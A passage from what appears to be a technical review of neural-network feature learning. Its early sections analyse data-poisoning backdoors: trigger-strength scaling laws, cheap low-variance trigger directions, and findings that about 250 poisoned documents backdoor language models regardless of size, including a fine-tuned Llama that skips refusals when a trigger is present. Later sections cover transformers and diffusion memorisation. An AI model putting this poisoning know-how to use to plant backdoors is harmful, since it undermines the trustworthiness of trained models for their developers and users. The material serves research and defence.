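Li and Liu take the falling percentages as support for their condition. But with the same trigger and kind of data, the condition implies a constant percentage. Instead, the number of poisoned images needed stayed roughly constant for training sets of 4,000 images or more. The attacks that fell short also fit this pattern. Across training sets of different sizes, 80 poisoned images gave a success rate of 1% or 7%, 100 gave 79%, and 120 gave 84% or 86%. The race against the noise explains this better, although it doesn't explain why the smallest training set needed more poisoned images than the others.

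### How strong the trigger has to be

An attacker with few poisoned examples can compensate with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik calculate this trade-off for a model of two Gaussian clouds. The attacker adds α·v to a share π of one class and relabels those points, where v has length 1 and α is the strength of the trigger. Since that class makes up half the data, the poison fraction over the whole training set is π/2.

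Two other quantities, S and T, matter. S is the distance from the centre of each cloud to the midpoint between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise. T converts the length of the trigger into the same units, so αT is the number of standard deviations by which the trigger moves a point. The trigger is perpendicular to the line between the clouds when both are measured in units of the noise, and the model minimises the squared error on unlimited data.

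Training on poisoned points gives a linear classifier a weight along the trigger direction that is roughly proportional to πα, where π is the poisoned share of the training data and α is how far the trigger moves each point. At test time, the trigger moves a point by α in the same direction and changes the output by α times that weight, so the change is roughly proportional to πα². An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to have the same effect.

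The quadratic neuron has an additional term, (β/2)·(u·x)², where u is its feature direction. If u points along the trigger, the squared coordinate (u·x)² is about α² larger for poisoned points than for clean ones, and training makes the size of β proportional to πα². A triggered test point also has a squared coordinate of about α², so the term changes the output by an amount proportional to πα⁴. With this term, an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

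When π is small and α is large, both cases follow the same formula:

attack success rate = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · E/(1 + E))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. E is πα²T²/2 for the linear classifier and πα⁴T⁴/4 for the neuron that has learned the trigger direction. For a fixed success rate, E is fixed, so the required strength is

α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning

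α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning

With S = 1.5, a clean classifier is right 93% of the time, and a 90% success rate requires an E of about 3.1. The table gives the corresponding trigger strengths for T = 1.

| Share of the class poisoned (π) | Share of all training data | Strength needed, linear | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 79 | 11 |
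| 0.01% | 0.005% | 251 | 19 |

A trigger of strength 19 may be inconspicuous in high dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has length 100, so this trigger is about a fifth as long as the noise. The linear classifier would need a trigger two and a half times as long as the noise.

So the flexibility that lets a network learn useful features also makes it easier to attack. Seddik and Seddik warn that anyone who estimates the risk from a linear model will overestimate the trigger an attacker needs, and that the error grows as poisoned examples become rarer.

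The result assumes that u points along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik also analyse directions that only partly match it. The fourth-root law still holds if the overlap between u and the trigger is above about π^(1/4) of its maximum, and the square-root law replaces it below that. For π = 0.01%, the boundary is 10% of the maximum. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 1%, so a network that keeps its random features follows the linear law.

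When they trained u along with everything else, it reached at least 64% of the maximum overlap, well above the boundary. But they ran this check at π = 10%. The two laws differ most in the last row of the table, where the poison is a thousand times rarer, and the check doesn't show whether gradient descent also finds the trigger direction there.

The experimental support for the exponents is also limited. For the main comparison, Seddik and Seddik estimated the mean and covariance of two classes in each of three image datasets, drew Gaussian points with those statistics, and trained their models on the points. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2. This confirms the calculation for data with realistic covariances, but the models were never given an image, and π ranged only from 1% to 36%.

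More direct evidence comes from training a neural network in both regimes, on artificial data and on the three image datasets. At every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough in the feature-learning regime. This supports the direction of the effect, though not the exact powers.

In one of their comparisons, on the handwritten digits 3 and 8 with π = 1%, a trigger of strength 1 succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. The two models' clean accuracies were 97% and 85%, although under the theory they should be almost equal. The models therefore differed in more than how they handled the trigger, which may explain part of the gap in attack success.

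### Why a stronger training trigger can backfire

In Seddik and Seddik's model, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) finds that the attack success rate rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks, and then falls. The two results are compatible because Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in training and at test time, while Flynn and colleagues vary the training strength and hold the test trigger fixed. A fixed test trigger is realistic for physical attacks. Someone who plans to put a sticker on a stop sign can use a sticker of any size in the training images, but the real sign limits how large the sticker can be at test time.

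A simple example shows why the peak arises. Suppose a linear classifier must raise its output by 2 to fit the poisoned pictures. If the training trigger has strength 1, this takes a weight of 2 on the trigger direction, and if it has strength 10, a weight of 0.2. A test trigger of strength 1 then raises the output by 2 in the first case but by only 0.2 in the second. But if the training trigger is extremely weak, fitting the pictures through it would take a huge weight, so the classifier barely uses the trigger.

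For a classifier trained on the squared error, Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight on the trigger direction has the form

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data, the poison fraction and the penalty on large weights, but not on α. The weight grows in proportion to α at first, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then shrinks roughly as 1/α. For the logistic loss it also peaks at a finite strength, and falls at least about as fast as log(α)/α.

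The weight in Seddik and Seddik's linear model has the same form, and for small π it peaks near αT = √(2/π), which is about 14 for π = 1%. Their success rate still rises past this peak because they multiply the weight by the test trigger's strength, which equals the training strength α. The product grows like α² at first and then levels off. The curvature of their quadratic neuron also rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, so we should expect a peak there too if the test trigger is fixed.

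Flynn and colleagues also observed the peak in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2 × 2 pixel trigger in the corner of 5% of the training images, and averaged the results over 25 runs. For a test trigger of strength 0.5, the success rate rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger. The proofs cover only models that are linear in the input, so this experiment is the main evidence that the effect extends to networks that learn features.

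Clean accuracy also increased with the strength of the training trigger. Poisoned pictures with a weak trigger look much like ordinary mislabelled ones, and fitting them reduces the weight on the true feature. If the trigger is strong, the classifier can use it to fit the poisoned pictures without reducing that weight.

Yet Seddik and Seddik find that clean accuracy hardly changes. The results differ because of the amount of data. With unlimited data, a smaller weight on the true feature doesn't matter much, because halving all of a classifier's weights leaves its predictions the same. Flynn and colleagues study data whose dimension is comparable to the number of training examples. The weights then include a random part that depends on the particular training set, and a smaller weight on the true feature is less likely to outweigh it. In their analysis of CIFAR-10, this random part accounted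 for about 20% of the variance of the classifier's output.

The peak gives a defender little protection, because an attacker can avoid the strongest triggers and train with a moderate one. The best training strength also rises as poison becomes rarer, roughly as one over the square root of the poison fraction, so an attacker with few poisoned examples can use quite a strong trigger before extra strength makes the attack less effective.

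### Directions in which the data barely vary

Two triggers of the same length can differ greatly in effect. In Seddik and Seddik's model the difference comes from

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise within each class. If the noise along the trigger direction has standard deviation s and is uncorrelated with the noise in other directions, T is simply 1/s. A trigger of length 1 is then ten standard deviations long where s = 0.1, but only a tenth of one where s = 10. The required strength is proportional to 1/T under both scaling laws, so the cheapest triggers point in directions where ordinary data hardly vary.

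Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that T is small when the trigger lies in directions where the data already vary, but their commentary describes it as large. Their experiments use the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker, and under the formula this direction needs the longest trigger. An attacker willing to use an unusual direction could therefore succeed with much shorter triggers than those in the experiments.

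Other analyses agree with the formula. Flynn and colleagues prove that at any fixed training strength, their squared-error classifier puts the most weight on a trigger that lies along the direction of least variance. They found the same tendency for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 and for the ResNet-18. Intuitively, a classifier can put a large weight on a low-variance direction without adding much noise to its output on ordinary pictures.

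Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, reach the same conclusion without assuming a linear classifier. They call an attack successful if, as training data increases, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as the errors of a model trained on clean data. For Gaussian data and a fixed poison fraction, the best trigger again lies along the direction of least variance, and its length must be at least of order √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples.

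The required trigger length grows with n because the standard of success gets stricter. As the clean model improves, even a small overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs becomes too large, and a longer trigger reduces the overlap. But the required length grows very slowly, by only about 40% when n increases from a thousand examples to a million.

If the data don't vary at all in some direction, there is no overlap to reduce, and Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger in that direction works however short it is. The always-black corner pixel is an example of such a direction, and Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity counts this kind of unused space. Photographs tend to lie close to a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel values, which may explain why triggers that people can't see often succeed.

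This theorem describes what a sufficiently flexible model can learn from enough data, but gradient descent may still be too slow to learn a very short trigger. In the race with q = 3, a trigger one-twentieth as long as the noise needs about 8,000 poisoned pictures to break even, whatever direction it points in. A quiet direction makes a short trigger easier to separate from ordinary data, but the network must still learn the trigger before it memorises the poisoned pictures.

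The experiments by Wang and colleagues support the theory only in part. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, triggers at right angles to the line between the classes worked best. But this was also the direction of least variance, so the simulation can't show which property mattered. On CIFAR-10, the team compared how much four attacks change each direction relative to its normal variation. The three more subtle attacks made larger relative changes in low-variance directions than the fourth, BadNets. Their designers apparently found these directions without aiming for them.

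They also varied the brightness of a BadNets patch on a scale from 0 to 255. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images classified with the attacker's label rose from 87% at a brightness of 15 to 99% at 30. This is consistent with the peak that Flynn and colleagues found, provided the patch had the same brightness in training and testing, as it does in the setting that Wang and colleagues analyse.

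### A near-constant number of documents

All of these statistical models use a poison fraction, the share of the training data that is poisoned. An attacker may control only a few web pages in a large language model's training set of billions of words, so it matters a great deal whether an attack's success depends on the fraction of poisoned examples or on their number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which of the two matters. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest had about 22 times as much training data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they added 100, 250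 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. They ran each setup three times, which gave 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. When perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was noticeably degraded.

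The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one, yet they worked about equally well. The models also acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

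Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, using poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Self-reinforcing growth would have this effect, because the response to the trigger can build on itself between steps but not within a single step.

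The most useful experiments for testing the theories are those on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Using a method that searches for simple formulas, they fitted the results with

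attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^p)

where n is the total number of examples and p the number of poisoned ones. According to this fit, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact form means little. But a hundredfold increase in clean data clearly did not require anything like a hundredfold increase in poison. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, success rates passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three sizes of training set, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

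### From fractions to counts

Seddik and Seddik present their fourth-root law as a possible mechanism for these results. The law does make the size of the training set matter less. If an attacker keeps the number of poisoned examples constant while the training set grows 22-fold, the trigger has to become 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times under the square-root law.

But when the trigger stays the same, the law implies that the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the training set, because for a fixed α, a fixed success rate requires a fixed π. If 250 documents were the minimum for the smallest of the language models, the largest would need about 5,400. Yet Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, and 250 documents were enough for both.

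The same phrase may act as a stronger trigger in a larger model, since larger models learn from fewer examples. This might explain part of the result for models trained from scratch, but it can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same and only the amount of clean data changed. It also doesn't explain why the two smaller models were about equally easy to poison with half and with double the usual amount of data.

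The fourth-root law fails here because Seddik and Seddik look for the weights that minimise the average loss over unlimited data, and only proportions affect an average. A model trained on a finite dataset for a limited time doesn't necessarily reach that minimum.

The update rule suggests a simpler explanation. A clean document doesn't contain the trigger, so in a model like the two-patch network, training on it leaves the response to the trigger unchanged. Each poisoned document raises the response a little. If the model reads each document once at a constant learning rate, the final response depends on how many poisoned documents it has read, regardless of how many clean ones come in between. When a model goes through its data repeatedly, whether it learns the trigger before it fits the noise also depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their fraction of the data.

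This explanation is only approximate for language models, whose inner layers process triggered and clean text with the same weights. It implies that cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth should require about 16 times as many poisoned examples. In the experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80% success did rise, but only from 20 to 90.

Li and Liu's theorem offers another possibility. Its condition depends on n/K, the number of examples that contain a given feature. If larger collections of text also contain more distinct features, n/K could stay roughly constant, and so could the number of poisoned documents needed. This is speculative, and it wouldn't explain the experiments in which Souly and colleagues added more clean data of the same kind.

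Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The backdoor in the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues survived 100 epochs of clean training, but those in the language models were less durable. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

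Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two backdoored versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 examples brought the success rate of the German-switching backdoor below 30%. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor in the models trained from scratch would survive the safety training that usually follows pretraining. So 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, but an attacker who wants it to last until release may need more.

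## How well the model fits real networks and other theories

The explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents applied an update rule for two-layer networks to language models with billions of weights. Whether this is justified depends on what the proofs assume and how real networks behave when those assumptions fail.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems usually assume that feature vectors are perpendicular, but real classes often look alike. Suppose the features of two classes have a cosine of 0.9, and an ordinary ReLU neuron responds to both. Early in training, each picture of the first class raises the neuron's response to that class's feature by 1 unit, and each picture of the second class lowers it by 0.9. The net increase is a tenth of what it would be with perpendicular features, while the effect of each picture's own noise stays the same, so the network is more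 likely to memorise.

The proofs also require the noise in different pictures to be independent, so that in practice only picture i changes ρᵢ. Photographs that share a background violate this condition. The background then acts as a feature, often a spurious one, so the calculation may still apply if the background is counted as a feature instead of noise.

Third, the model assumes that training changes only the first layer. Every neuron in the first group counts towards class +1 with a fixed weight of 1/m, so a correctly labelled picture cannot lower γ. If the output weights change too, they and the neurons' responses can amplify each other, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Shang and colleagues that the output layer's starting values then affect how well the network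 generalises.

The starting weights have to be small, so that all pictures have about the same gradient weight gᵢ while the feature competes with the noise. Large starting weights can put the network in the lazy regime. But the weights can't be too small either. Let s be a neuron's typical initial response to a picture's noise. The proof by Cao and colleagues needs s to exceed the combined overlap of that noise with the noise of the other pictures, which is about n/√d in the worst case. For q = 3, it also needs s to be below about 1/(m²n). Leaving out logarithms, both are possible only if

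n/√d < 1/(m²n), or d > m⁴n⁴

Each patch would need 1.6 billion pixel values with ten neurons per group and 20 pictures, and about 6 × 10²² with ten neurons per group and the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR10. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, which satisfies the condition only if the number of neurons per group times the number of pictures is at most 7, as with one neuron per group and seven pictures.

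Theorems for the ordinary ReLU have weaker requirements. Yuan and colleagues' theorem requires d to be above about n², so 3,072 values would be enough for 55 pictures. *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* (Karhadkar and colleagues, 2024) requires d to grow only in proportion to n, but CIFAR10 has far more pictures than pixel values per picture.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and simulations often follow the formulas even when the conditions are far from met. Yuan and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 pictures and d = 2,000. Their condition requires d to be at least a million in this case, but accuracy still changed in the predicted direction.

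Still, loose proofs explain only part of the gap. In the classifier built from noise, a training picture's own noise contributes 1 to the output, and the overlaps with other pictures contribute about √(n/d). For CIFAR10, √(n/d) is about 4, so a picture's own noise no longer determines its label. Yet ordinary networks fit random labels on CIFAR10, even when random pixels replace the photographs. They must therefore memorise in a more complicated way than adding up noise vectors.

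### Random labels in deeper networks

A deep network can memorise in some layers and learn features in others. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* by repeating the random-label experiment with data augmentation. At every step they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the pictures, and blended pairs of them with mixup. Each network consisted of a standard image network, called the encoder, followed by a small head that produced the prediction.

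To measure the quality of the encoder's features, the researchers classified each test picture by the true labels of the 20 training pictures whose encoder outputs were most similar to its own. The table gives the results for a ResNet18 encoder. All the trained networks fitted their training labels perfectly.

| Dataset | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels, augmented |
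|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% |

Without augmentation, training on random labels made the encoder worse than an untrained one, especially in the deeper layers. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 34.3% at the earliest layer tested and from 24.2% to 10.5% at the last. With augmentation, the encoder learned useful features even though the labels carried no information about the pictures. Its output predicted the true classes well and the random labels badly, while the head predicted the random labels well and the true classes badly, so the memorising happened in the last layers.

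Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to capacity. The network can't memorise every altered version of every picture separately, so it has to learn what the versions of one picture have in common. This resembles the competition between a shared pattern and noise, except that the shared pattern here identifies a single photograph instead of a class. The features that survive cropping and recolouring, such as shapes, are also useful for recognising classes. The two-patch model doesn't explain why memorisation stays in the head, because the model has only one trainable layer. It also gives no obvious reason why neither the training loss nor the encoder's accuracy improved for about 3,000 passes through the data, before both improved rapidly.

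### Reusing learned features

If early layers learn features that many tasks share, copying them into a new network should help. Yuan and colleagues analyse this using two tasks in the two-patch model. The feature patch is y·(u + v₁) in the first task and y·(u + v₂) in the second, so the tasks share u. One network trains on N₁ pictures from the first task. A second network starts with some neurons copied from the first and the rest random, then trains on N₂ pictures from the second task.

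When the second network copies all the neurons and both tasks have noise of standard deviation σ, it predicts well if

(N₁²·|u|⁴ + N₂²·|u + v₂|⁴) / ((N₁ + N₂)·σ⁴) is large compared with d

Without copying, the left-hand side is N₂·|u + v₂|⁴/σ⁴, as in Kou and colleagues' theorem. Copying therefore acts like a change in the number of pictures. With N₁ = 1,000 and N₂ = 100, copying between tasks with identical features has about the same effect as increasing N₂ to 918. If u makes up half the squared length of the second task's feature, copying is like increasing N₂ to 236. If the tasks share nothing, it is like reducing N₂ to 9, because the copied weights are large and respond mostly to the new pictures' noise. Copying neither helps nor hurts when u makes up about 32% of the squared length. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations, copying also lowered accuracy when the tasks had no feature in common.

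They also tested deep networks, copying parameters from a ResNet-101 into a ResNet-34. On two CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy rose from 90.8% without copying to 94.2% when the first task had twice as much data as the second, and to 97.2% when it had four times as much. On 20 CIFAR-100 classes, copying from the largest first task raised accuracy from 68.4% to 80.4%. With parameters copied from a VGG-16 into a VGG-13, accuracy rose only from 63.8% to 65.7%. These results agree with the direction the theorem predicts. But they enlarged the first task by adding classes, which also made its features more varied, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of N₁.

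### Transformers

A transformer uses attention, which takes a weighted average of the patches. Han and Huang present a theorem by Jiang and colleagues (2024) for a small transformer with one attention step. Each picture has one feature patch, and the rest are noise. If n·SNR² is above some constant, the transformer learns to attend to the feature patch and its test loss is close to zero. If n·SNR² is too low, it attends to noise patches instead. It still fits its training data, but its test loss is high.

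The race between feature and noise therefore also occurs in a transformer, but the threshold there depends on n·SNR², whereas in the ordinary ReLU network it depends on n·d·SNR⁴. With 1,000 pictures (n), a dimension (d) of 100 million and an SNR of 0.005, n·d·SNR⁴ is 62.5 and n·SNR² is 0.025. If the unknown constants are close to 1, the ReLU network would predict well and the transformer would not.

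The theorem is also limited because practitioners usually train transformers with Adam. Han and Huang describe a result by Zou and colleagues in which a network trained with Adam predicts much worse than one trained with gradient descent. In that model, the feature occupies a single pixel of brightness 1, while each picture's noise occupies s random pixels of typical size σ. The sign version of Adam moves every weight by the same amount η, so the response to the feature grows by at most η per step, and the response to the noise by about η·s·σ. With s = 100 and σ = 0.1, the noise response grows ten times as fast. Zou and colleagues' theorem gives a test error of at least 50% for Adam and close to zero for gradient descent. Li and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a two-layer transformer trained with the sign version of Adam.

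Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam can help a network learn a neglected core feature, which seems to contradict this. But Adam strengthens any pattern whose gradient is small for each weight, whether that pattern is a subtle core feature or noise spread over many pixels. Which of these it strengthens more depends on the data, so theorems about gradient descent may not predict what a transformer learns under Adam.

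### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise that has been added to its training pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The added noise is separate from ξ, which is part of the original picture.

*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (2024) compares a diffusion model with a classifier on two-patch data. When n·SNR² is of order 1, the classifier learns either mostly the feature or mostly the noise. The diffusion model learns both to a similar degree, and the ratio of its response to the feature μ to its response to the noise ξ is of order n·SNR². This is probably because a classifier's gradient shrinks once one pattern accounts for the labels, whereas a diffusion model has to reconstruct the whole picture. Diffusion models may therefore be less prone to shortcuts than classifiers, but their training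 favours storing details of individual pictures more than a classifier's does.

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would only reproduce its training pictures, because when the added noise is weak, the best estimate of the original picture is the nearest training picture. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) therefore argue that benign overfitting, in which a classifier memorises its training set and still predicts well, does not carry over to diffusion models.

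Real diffusion models do generate new pictures, because they generalise first and memorise later. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. It counted a generated face as a copy if the nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many photographs there were. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs. With 32,768 photographs, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would start copying before its image quality levelled off.

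Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in larger image models and in a diffusion model for text. They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate faces from the same random noise. Until memorisation began, the generated faces were nearly identical, so the models must have learned patterns common to both sets. Later, each model's faces came to resemble its own training set.

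The escape times in the two-patch model scale in the same way. The feature's escape time doesn't depend on the number of pictures n, and the escape time of a single picture's noise is proportional to n.

However, this timing doesn't require feature learning. Bonnaire and colleagues derived it for a network whose first layer stays frozen at random values. Favero and colleagues derived a lower bound for lazy models. If s is now the strength of the added noise, fitting the details around one training picture takes a time of at least order

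n / s^ν

where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. In small networks, they measured the same scaling in both the lazy and the feature-learning regimes.

The regime does affect what a model can generate. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, calculated all of lazy training when n is proportional to d. The model first learns the covariance of the data, meaning how strongly pixels vary together. It then fits its training loss through narrow corrections around each training picture, and loses the covariance in the process. It copies training pictures only after a far longer time. Until then, its output is always approximately Gaussian, which is much too simple to describe faces. To do better, a model needs feature learning, an architecture suited to pictures, or data that vary in only a few dimensions. The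 success of diffusion models is therefore evidence against a purely lazy account, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from feature learning.

Researchers disagree about what sets the time of memorisation. Favero and colleagues found that it depends on the number of training steps, and hardly at all on the number of pictures per step. Bonnaire and colleagues found that it still grew with the training set size, n, when every step used all the pictures. Marion and Wu confirmed the growth with n on CIFAR-10, but found that the number of steps before memorisation was inversely proportional to the batch size. If that held for batches as large as the training set, memorisation time would not grow with n when every step used all the pictures. Marion and Wu tested only batches of 16 to 128 pictures, so this relationship may not hold for larger ones.

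Marion and Wu also found an effect that neither the two-patch model nor the lazy theory explains. As training went on, the generated pictures became more realistic, then less, then more again, whether they were compared with training or test pictures. Marion and Wu didn't see this on ImageNet. They think early stopping and the growth with n largely explain why practical models don't memorise, and that the more important question is what the models learn before that.

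### Other theories of feature learning

Several theories drop the division of each picture into feature and noise, and they answer different questions.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, asked how to keep a network learning features as it gets wider. Suppose the output is the sum of N neuron responses, with random signs, divided by √N. To change the output by 1, each response has to change by only 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons, and this change approaches zero as N grows. If the sum is divided by N instead, each response has to change by about 1. Yang and Hu extended this reasoning to deep networks and worked out how the starting weights and learning rate of each layer should depend on width. Their theory covers many architectures that the two-patch theorems don't. In both their theory and the feature-plus-noise account, scale decides whether features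 develop, but their theory doesn't by itself identify which patterns in a dataset the network will prefer.

For a target that depends on only a few hidden directions, theorists have asked how much data feature learning saves. Han and Huang's example of this work is the theorem by Ba and colleagues about one gradient step. The step has to be large, because after a small one the network still can't beat the best linear model. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks Can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied targets that are polynomials of degree p in r hidden directions. In d dimensions, a fixed kernel needs about d^p examples, whereas a network that first takes one step on its inner layer needs about

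d²·r + d·r^p

With d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, this is about two million examples instead of a trillion. As in the two-patch model, averaging the gradient over examples picks out a shared direction. But here the inputs are pure Gaussian noise, so the useful direction is no stronger than any other and can be found only through its relation to the labels. The two-patch model can't describe this case, because its feature is a fixed pattern in the pictures.

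In *The Merged-Staircase Property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied which combinations of inputs a network can learn quickly. One example is the target y = x₁ + x₁x₂, where each input is +1 or −1. At first x₂ gives a neuron no useful signal, because the average of y·x₂ over all inputs is 0. The term x₁ is easy to learn, and once a neuron is active mainly for x₁ = +1, the average of y·x₂ over its active inputs is 1, so it can learn x₂ too. A target like this is called a staircase because each term adds only one new input to those already learned. The target x₁x₂ alone, which is XOR, has no single-input term to learn first, which is why it was slow to learn in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis.

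The theories so far describe artificial data whose features the theorist knows. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for Feature Learning in Neural Networks and Backpropagation-Free Machine Learning Models*, instead measure what a trained network responds to. They calculate the average gradient outer product,

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

where the gradient is with respect to the input pixels. If the output is f(x) = 3x₁, for instance, G has a 9 in the entry for the first pixel and zeros everywhere else. In trained networks, the product WᵀW of the first layer's weight matrix with itself closely matched G, and a similar relation held in deeper layers. They also built G into a kernel method, which then learned features without a neural network.

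In the two-patch model, a network that has learned the feature has a large G in the direction of μ. For photographs, where nobody knows μ, one can still calculate G to see whether a network responds to a bird or its background. But G describes a particular network's sensitivity, and doesn't explain why training made it sensitive to one pattern before another.

### Features composed from other features

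A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, which consist of edges and curves. The two-patch model has no such levels. Favero and colleagues studied them using strings from an artificial grammar. A hidden symbol at the top turns into two symbols, each of these turns into two more, and after three levels the result is a string of eight visible letters. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each hidden symbol has four rules for what it can turn into.

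A single top symbol can therefore produce 4⁷ = 16,384 different strings. The symbol is a feature that all of them share, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed vector, so a neuron can't detect it simply by lining up with a recurring pattern. A network has to learn first that certain pairs of letters are interchangeable, then that certain pairs of those pairs are. With v symbols per level and m rules per symbol, learning the rules up to level ℓ takes about

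v·m^(ℓ+1)

examples. Here that is 256, 1,024 and 4,096 for the three levels. Adding a fourth level would double the length of the strings and quadruple the number of examples needed, while the number of possible strings would rise from 262,144 to about 17 billion. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, presents this slow growth as a reason why diffusion models can learn from a feasible amount of data.

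Favero and colleagues trained large diffusion models on such strings, using Yang and Hu's scaling to ensure feature learning. A model trained on 256 strings generated valid strings only by copying, while a model trained on 16,384 generated more than 85% valid strings well before it started to copy. One grammar, with five levels and three rules per symbol, takes about 12,000 examples to learn in full. A model trained on 1,024 of its strings learned the lower levels but produced the top levels correctly only once it began copying. Before then, its strings were correct in their parts but inconsistent as a whole, much like the faces that the models trained on 2,048 photographs produced before memorisation.
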